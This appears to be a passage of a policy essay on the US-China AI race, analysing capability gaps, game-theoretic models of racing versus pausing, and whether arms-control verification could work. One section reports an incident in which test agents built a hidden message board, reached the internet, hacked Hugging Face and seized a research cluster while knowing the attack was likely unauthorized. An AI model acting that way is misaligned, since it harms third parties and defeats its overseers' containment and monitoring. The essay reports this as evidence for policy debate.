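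Some news reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages are of little use for deciding how long a country can pause. When two models score nearly 100% on an easy test, their scores barely differ even if one model is a year ahead.

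The lags in the table are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from Mythos Preview's April release to match it, with a plausible range of about seven to 12 months. That is several months longer than the backward-looking gap, though the estimate relies on extending trend lines.

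Even a good forecast would not settle how cautious the United States can be. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China gets some of its capability from its own chips, talent and data, and the rest from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models. If the American share is large, Kokotajlo is right that an American slowdown would slow China too.

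Some evidence suggests that it is large. Alexander's conversion implies that a tenfold advantage in computing should put American models one to two years ahead, but most measurements find a lead of about half a year, so something is helping China make up the difference. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that analysts don't think this is the only explanation. Chinese developers may also be getting more out of their chips. Alexander saw no strong evidence of this in 2025, but he wrote before the release of the models that narrowed the gap in 2026.

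According to anonymous sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot thinks the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. If its progress slowed in proportion, American companies could work at half speed without losing ground to it. But the time between releases is a crude measure of progress, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate how much American restrictions hurt them.

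### What second place costs

A six-month lead in AI matters much more if it lets one state dominate the others than if the loser can catch up the following year. Supporters of racing expect AI to eventually bring a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead would be enough. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Turning better software into military strength also takes factories and large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow.

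A rival that has fallen behind could also catch up through theft. Security experts grade AI developers on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three and don't expect quick fixes to get them to level five.

Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when someone walked on the Moon, but military AI will keep improving, and other countries will copy each advance. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, frighten it into permanent submission, or destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever.

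They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories, huge investments and practical skill, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, software and people who change jobs. But AI runs on chips made with this lithography, so America and its allies may have a durable lead in computing power even if their lead in models keeps shrinking.

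Bauschard objects to talk of a single lead, because one country might have the best model while another has more robots, drones and power stations. He thinks a lead is dangerous when it lets one side do something the other can't stop, which a higher place on a leaderboard doesn't show. For example, one side might be able to disable the other's weapons with cyberattacks that the other can neither detect nor recover from.

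These are good reasons to doubt that every month counts, but they are less reassuring about a large lead, because even a temporary advantage can do permanent harm if a state uses it. Arbel and Tokson call an unprovoked war of domination a moral abomination, but a government that had fallen far behind would not want to rely on its rival's moral restraint. Its nuclear weapons would be better protection. Arbel and Tokson, like Fearon, doubt that even very advanced AI could disable them.

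### If AI speeds up its own development

The racing side's best reply is that a small lead might grow, because once AI can do most AI research, whoever reaches that point first will improve their AI much faster than everyone else.

Suppose one country reaches that point six months before its rival, and its research then runs at *k* times the usual speed. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have made 6*k* months of ordinary progress. If it first pauses for three months, it will have made 3*k*:

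| Speed of research (*k*) | Lead without a pause | Lead after a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 30 months |

At ten times the usual speed, half a year's head start becomes five years of ordinary progress. The pause gives up two and a half of those years, which is why caution seems like such a large sacrifice to people who expect rapid self-improvement. Yet the leader would still end up much further ahead than it began. If it paused for longer than its head start, however, the rival would pull rapidly ahead instead. So if self-improvement is very fast, how long the leader can safely pause depends mainly on how soon the rival will catch up, which is hard to know.

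Arbel and Tokson doubt that *k* would stay high, because new technologies usually bring diminishing returns and even a brilliant AI researcher needs chips and electricity. They also expect rivals to catch up once their own AI starts improving itself, but this follows only if the leader's progress slows. If both countries speed up by the same amount, the follower stays six months behind, and the gap in capability grows. The argument over *k* is still open, since Amodei and Epoch AI disagree about whether progress has sped up even now.

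Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that a country gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it stays in control of that AI, and that rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely. The advantage could still be large, but the leading country might not be the one that holds it. A government that is behind therefore has reason to worry whether or not the leader keeps control.

They put the whole argument into a set of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The dangers of a race reduce the value of joint racing to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the value of racing alone to 3:

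| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in this table it is still never worse than restraint. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 either way. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. A cautious government with these payoffs would race in case B does.

Their case for restraint therefore also requires that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If B races with probability *q* when A shows restraint and probability *r* when A races, then restraint is worth 3(1 − *q*) to A and racing is worth 3 − 2*r*. Restraint is better if *r* is more than one and a half times *q*. For example, if B has a 20% chance of racing when A shows restraint, A should hold back only if racing would raise that chance above 30%. If B is more than two thirds likely to race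 even if A shows restraint, A should race whatever effect that has on B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact thresholds mean little, but A's best choice clearly depends heavily on how B would react.

### Who benefits from the race story

Companies have told Washington for years that caution means losing to China, often while asking the government for something. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was just a sales pitch.

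Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules. The chief executive of Scale AI, a defence contractor that won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, also warned Congress about China's military spending on AI.

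None of this proves that the race is imaginary. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere, and a company can make money from a claim that happens to be true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also compete for customers if China had no AI industry at all. The pressure on each of them to move quickly doesn't depend on what their lobbyists say. (Transformer has interests to declare as well, and does. Its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped the case for chip controls.)

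The lobbying is a better reason to distrust what companies say about the burden of safety rules, and the fight over chips is another. Nvidia has pressed to sell advanced chips to China, and David Sacks, who opposed safety rules as President Trump's AI adviser, also worked to loosen the controls on chip sales. They argue that America benefits if Chinese companies depend on its technology. But by Alexander's conversion, letting a tenfold advantage in computing shrink to a twofold one would set the United States back eight to 17 months, compared with less than a week for the safety bills.

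A false or exaggerated story about an AI race can still put pressure on states once governments act on it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose goals don't quite match its users'. China's generals can read that order, and they have to plan for a US military that carries it out.

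## Would rivals still race if they saw the danger?

Two governments could both fear losing control of AI and still race if each feared losing to the other more. What they do depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with defeat, how likely they think racing is to cause one, and what each expects its rival to do. Fairly small changes in these beliefs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does.

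### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states, A and B, each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. Pausing means holding back until the system is safe, so one of them still eventually builds it. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

A state that races while the other pauses always wins, but it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, each has its own independent 15% chance. Both projects then stay safe with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which leaves a 27.75% chance of catastrophe. A's expected payoffs are:

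| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36125 − 0.2775*C* |

(The 0.36125 is half of 0.7225, because A wins half of the joint races that end safely.)

If B pauses, A gains by racing only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* is below 0.35/0.15 = 2.33. If B races, A gains by pausing only if −0.15*C* is more than 0.36125 − 0.2775*C*, which means *C* is above 0.36125/0.1275 = 2.83. The same two states can therefore be in three different situations:

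| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.33 to 2.83 | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above 2.83 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is always best |

One way to interpret *C* is to imagine a government that must choose between a certain but safe defeat and a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe. It would gamble if the chance of catastrophe was below 1/(1 + *C*), which is 30% when *C* is 2.33 and 26% when *C* is 2.83. A government that would refuse to run a 26% risk of catastrophe to escape certain defeat should therefore pause, even if its rival races. A government that considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe has a *C* of 0, and with these numbers it always races.

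Defeat might be more bearable than that. If a safe loss is worth 0.5, joint pausing is worth 0.75. Against a pauser, racing is then better than pausing only if *C* is below 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. Against a racer, pausing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.541875 − 0.2775*C*, so pausing is better if *C* is above 0.116875/0.1275 = 0.92. Both thresholds fall by about two thirds. Governments can therefore make a race less likely by making defeat less frightening, as well as by taking the danger more seriously.

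The case for pausing against a racer assumes that a second racer adds a second risk. Suppose instead that only the winner's carelessness matters, because the loser never finishes its system. If B races, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whatever A does. A gets −0.15*C* by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. Pausing is still the best reply to a pause when *C* is above 2.33, so the game is a stag hunt for every *C* above that value.

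Both governments also have to see the danger. If *C* is 5 for A and 1 for B, A pauses and B races. Pausing is A's best option, but A loses the race and still faces a 15% chance of catastrophe.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The two states in this example are equally capable, unlike the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a similar game in which one state may be ahead. They add three quantities to the cost of losing control, *C*:

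- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better winning is than losing safely. It runs from 0 to 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 extra capability, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's precautions, not the loser's.

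Their formulas give these thresholds when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1, and the rivals are either level or 0.2 apart. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both do the same.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Any *C* | *C* above 1.35 |
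| Laggard, behind by 0.2 | *C* above 3.56 | *C* above 16.4 |

Pausing can be worthwhile here even if the rival races. Only the winner's carelessness matters, but the state that pauses might still win and so prevent the catastrophe. When the states are level, it wins 18% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race, as evenly matched states do when *C* is below 1.59. In Trust, they face a stag hunt, as evenly matched states do when *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

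Subversion is the most worrying of these for an American government that expects its own restraint to persuade China. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If both pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises to 38% and its payoff, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, rises to 0.21. The leader still does better by pausing than by joining the race, since it wins 62% of the time and racing would add to the danger. The laggard races because it is behind, even though both states see the same danger and consider it equally bad.

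The race is not a stag hunt at this gap, so trust wouldn't help, but sharing the benefits could. If a safe loss were worth half as much as a win, the laggard would pause once *C* passed 1.28 instead of 3.56. But it would have to believe the promise to share, which is Fearon's problem of shifting power again.

Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, evenly matched states need a *C* of only 0.76 to join a pause and 2.16 to pause alone. In their equations, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. Racing improves a state's chances less when luck matters more, which is similar to what Emery-Xu and colleagues found when they varied how decisive a small lead was.

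### How much depends on the 15%

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%. The 15% is a compromise between these figures, but the game requires an estimate of how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause, which none of the surveys measured.

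In the worked example, if a lone racer's chance of causing a catastrophe is *r*, the two thresholds are 1/(2*r*) − 1 and 1/(2*r*) − 0.5:

| Chance of catastrophe from one racer | Racing against a pauser pays if | Pausing against a racer pays if |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* is below 9 | *C* is above 9.5 |
| 10% | *C* is below 4 | *C* is above 4.5 |
| 15% | *C* is below 2.33 | *C* is above 2.83 |
| 30% | *C* is below 0.67 | *C* is above 1.17 |

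Two officials who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%. The benefit of a pause also depends on how much of the risk it removes. If a joint pause still left a 5% chance of catastrophe, racing against a rival that paused would be the better choice until *C* reached 3.75, compared with 2.33 if the pause removed all the risk.

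Allowing states only to race or pause also makes restraint look more stable than it would be. Roussel and colleagues defend this two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, but a government can also choose something in between. In their game, with two equally advanced states, *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and *C* at 3, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.5 by pausing too and only 0.33 by racing. But if it could take a 1% risk for a proportionately small advantage, it would get 0.504. Each state would then be tempted to cheat slightly, and its rival would be tempted to respond. In the Oxford model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams can choose any level of safety, such gradual cuts to safety drive the race.

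Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate option might change their results. They also acknowledge that their game is simplified in other ways. It has one round and two players, treats each country as one decision-maker, and ends when the first superintelligence appears. In reality, the losing country might go on to build a dangerous system of its own, which would strengthen the case for pausing.

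### Changing speed as the race goes on

Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle.

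A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a smaller rate β. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed compared with pacing. Compared with both firms pacing, both racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's speed stays the same. The outcome changes at these two amounts.

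Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 10% and safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If going beyond safe limits brings a constant yearly risk, the results are roughly:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

When the risk is below 10%, firms profit more if they both race than if they both pace, even after accounting for the risk. Between 10% and 15%, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither will pace if it expects the other to race. Above 15%, the leading firm would slow down at least briefly even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

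The middle band has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it widens as a rival's progress becomes more harmful. If two states cared only about relative gains, the extreme form of the realist concern, α and β would be nearly equal. The states would gain almost nothing by advancing together, so they could sustain pacing at almost any level of risk. But the upper limit would stay the same, so the range in which distrust could cause a race would be at its widest.

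In this model, faster safety research favours pacing. So does patience, because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may race forever, because a pause would be long and its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout.

When pacing works, the leader also has to wait while the follower catches up at full speed, before the two advance together. If the United States and China behaved like these firms, an American slowdown would end with the two countries level. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that America can slow down and still keep its lead.

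### What a hidden model does to restraint

A laboratory's best system may be unknown to outsiders, so Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm's progress stays hidden until release. A firm that had promised to pace could secretly race throughout the delay. If the delay lasts *L* years, the firm would build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), and its rival would respond too late to erase it.

If the risk is very low, pacing fails however short the delay. If it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short. With the values used above, and assuming that firms discount future profits at 25% a year, their formula gives these limits:

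| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 10.2% | 3 months |
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 12% | 3 years and 3 months |

Because the inputs are invented, the general pattern is more useful than the exact number of months. When the risk only just justifies restraint, a delay of a few months in learning about rivals' progress can make restraint break down. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got a model of about the same strength. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in companies, as Amodei has proposed, so that rivals would learn about progress before a release.

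Fudenberg and Koh model firms that want to maximise profits. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but profit is a poor stand-in for what those governments want. A firm that falls behind loses customers, whereas a state that falls behind might fear conquest and could respond by attacking. States also care about more than the money they would lose in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain among firms that took the harm to society into account, and presumably the same is true of governments that care whether their people survive.

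### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should want to avoid a race. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

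If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what it was building, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win the race themselves. But rivals who don't understand superintelligence aren't racing to build it, so there is no need to beat them. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret, and rivals who think they might win are probably so close behind that the leader has no time for safety. Rivals could also erase the lead by stealing the work, and preventing that would give them more reason to attack.

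Even if the project gets past that danger, a system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly for one state to pull so far ahead that nobody could respond, and that is when its makers would find it hardest to control.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end democracy at home, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Many Americans want to win the race in order to protect democracy, so they should take this danger particularly seriously.

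Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could work without perfect verification.

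The best reply is that a state could see the danger and still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would leave Americans either dead or at China's mercy. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will build it, because that is the smaller risk. The decision is terrible for humanity, since people would at least survive Chinese domination, but it makes sense for a state that puts its own survival above everything else.

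Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could reduce the 20% chance of Chinese superintelligence. If that chance fell below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back. The argument then depends on how well the agreement works, and the racing side's assumptions make it harder for an agreement to work. In the worked example, *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the gap between winning and losing. A decisive advantage makes defeat much worse, which lowers *C* and favours racing. It probably also makes a race more dangerous, which raises *r* and favours pausing. The assumptions alone therefore don't settle whether racing or pausing is better.

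The illustration also assumes that cheating gains little. It assigns a lone racer a value of 2, but a government might place a far higher value on controlling a superintelligence that no army could resist. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't rule out that a government would think it could probably keep control and expect to dominate everyone else. Their argument should still worry such a government, because a rival could foresee the same advantage and attack before the project was finished.

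### The Hugging Face incident

Governments act on what they believe about the danger, and in the summer of 2026 they got some new evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company's agents came to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from each other. On May 12, one of them left a note in an internal service for installing software, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found ways to use the service as a message board and as a route to the internet. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, but the team did not realise how significant the board was. Agents had set up a new one by July 8.

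Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. While looking for answers, agents broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the agents continued. They then returned to OpenAI's network and took full control of a research cluster before security staff noticed on July 19. Most agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they had misread how the test was scored.

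About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a METR investigation summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

People did eventually stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards for the test. But an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, almost two months before the company stopped them. The people handling the July outage didn't know this. In the worked example, the incident is a reason to raise *r*, the chance that a careless developer causes a catastrophe. It provides little evidence about *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be. The incident was also public, so each government knows the other has seen it, which matters in a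 stag hunt.

### What leaders and the public think

Some leaders of the rival companies have changed their minds. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it might sometimes have to pace capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. By September 12, Sam Altman was also calling for a slowdown (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

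Three weeks later, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" because of its benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). The two positions are compatible, because someone can accept a good deal of ordinary harm, such as fraud or lost jobs, and still refuse a serious risk of catastrophe.

But company leaders don't decide what states do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a winner's advantage close to 1 and little concern about who might control the winner. They also note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first.

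Experts have been worried for longer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect it much sooner.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the public has become more worried too, but the polls they cite can't show a trend:

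| Poll of Americans | Finding |
|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe |

The polls asked different questions, so the change from 61% to 64% isn't evidence of a rise. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's authors work there. Roussel and colleagues add that governments created safety institutes and that 28 countries signed a declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These steps show that officials had started to take the risk seriously, but they predate the Trump administration's effort to remove what it considered unnecessary barriers to winning the race.

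Newer polls show public opinion turning against part of the AI race, though perhaps for reasons other than its danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Fortune (2026) cited in September, 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Opposition over electricity bills could slow a race as effectively as fear of extinction. But it gives a government no reason to believe that racing is dangerous, and it might disappear if electricity became cheaper.

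These surveys leave out the people whose beliefs matter most. None included the Chinese public, and no poll can show how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing the race. The best evidence of what leaders believe is what they are willing to give up, and so far that evidence is much clearer for the companies than for either government.

### How distrust can cause the race it expects

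In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers as a sign that the companies face a coordination problem, where each wants to stop if the others do.

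This may be right, but the answers are weak evidence. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to stop, so it would have the same reason to say it favoured a joint pause. Its rivals therefore can't tell from such a statement whether it would stop.

Doubts like these can start a race between states that would both rather avoid one. If *C* is 2.5 in the worked example, the states are in a stag hunt. Joint pausing is worth 0.5 to each state and joint racing −0.33. A state should pause only if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will. If both states are 60% confident, both race. Each then concludes from the other's racing that its suspicion was right, although its rival raced only because it had the same suspicion.

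Greater fear of catastrophe reduces the trust that states need. When racers' risks add up, a state with a *C* above 2.83 needs none, but when only the winner's carelessness matters, it always needs some:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Confidence needed if only the winner's carelessness matters |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |

The race story that companies tell to resist regulation can push confidence below these levels. Politicians in both the United States and China tell it too, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. A Chinese official who hears this has less reason to expect American restraint, and so more reason to speed up. American politicians can then cite China's acceleration as proof that they were right.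 Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that China and Russia could reasonably interpret Amodei's 2024 hope that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a threat to their security.

*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster, even between two sensible firms that would otherwise have stopped. At intermediate trust, two sensible firms could either stop immediately or race until disaster. An endless race between them becomes very unlikely only when trust is high.

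Letting each firm see quickly when the other stops doesn't always help. In this model a firm that stops can't start again, so each would prefer to stop second. If trust is intermediate and each firm can see fairly quickly that the other has stopped, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. If they can see it even faster, a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow almost at once, so stopping first becomes safe.

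## Could cheating be detected in time?

Cheating ruins an agreement only if the cheat gets far enough ahead before the others can respond. Suppose a state needs *B* months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, its rivals take *D* months to detect the work, and they take another *R* months to stop it or catch up. The agreement protects them if

*D* + *R* < *B*

*D* is longer than the time a satellite or an informant needs to pick something up, because analysts then have to convince their own government that it is a violation. It also depends on luck. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose monitors have a 20% chance of noticing a secret project in any given month, so that they take five months on average, and a response takes three months:

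| Breakout time (*B*) | Time left for detection | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months | 99% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 87% |
| 8 months | 5 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 20% |

If breakout takes 12 months, average detection and response times leave four months to spare, but cheating would still succeed 13% of the time. A government that expected success to let it dominate the world might accept those odds. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger only just justifies restraint, even a few months' delay in learning about a rival's progress can end that restraint.

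Monitors can improve their chances by shortening *D* or lengthening *B*. Inspectors mostly shorten *D*, while keeping chips away from secret projects lengthens *B*, because a project with fewer chips takes longer.

### What an inspector learns

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save much of that money by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom do so because inspections would reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

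In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal must be transparent enough that the first state expects cheating not to pay. It must also be secure enough that the second state isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first requirement for a deal policed without inspectors is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a short period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors catch the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the joint benefit of the deal, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than without a deal, and *k* is the cost of the work. If λ is 10%, *S* is 2 and *k* is 0.1, the requirement becomes harder to meet as the prize grows:

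| Prize for successful cheating (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 39% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 25 | Even certain detection is not enough |

A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive is near the bottom of this table. It would need almost perfect monitoring, which usually means letting inspectors see more, but the second requirement limits how much they can see. If a state had to open ten sites to be believed but could safely open only five, no deal would be possible, even if both governments wanted one.

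After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission.

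AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. An inspector who reads training code to check for a forbidden method learns the method, whereas an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one.

A similar problem has already arisen between an American company and an American evaluator. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers.

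This arrangement suggests a partial solution, in which a go-between sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. But both governments would have to trust the go-between, and compliance might be hard to judge. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

### Civilian and military AI look alike

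Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the AI cartel, think two features of a technology largely determine whether states can inspect it. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its civilian uses from its military ones. The harder this is, the more inspectors need to see. The second is how widely a country uses the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

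"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and finds almost no agreements on those that were both widespread and hard to distinguish from civilian technology, such as drones and cyber weapons. States reached agreements more often when only one of the two problems was present. For example, civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but a country does nuclear work in relatively few places, so inspectors can visit them without seeing much else.

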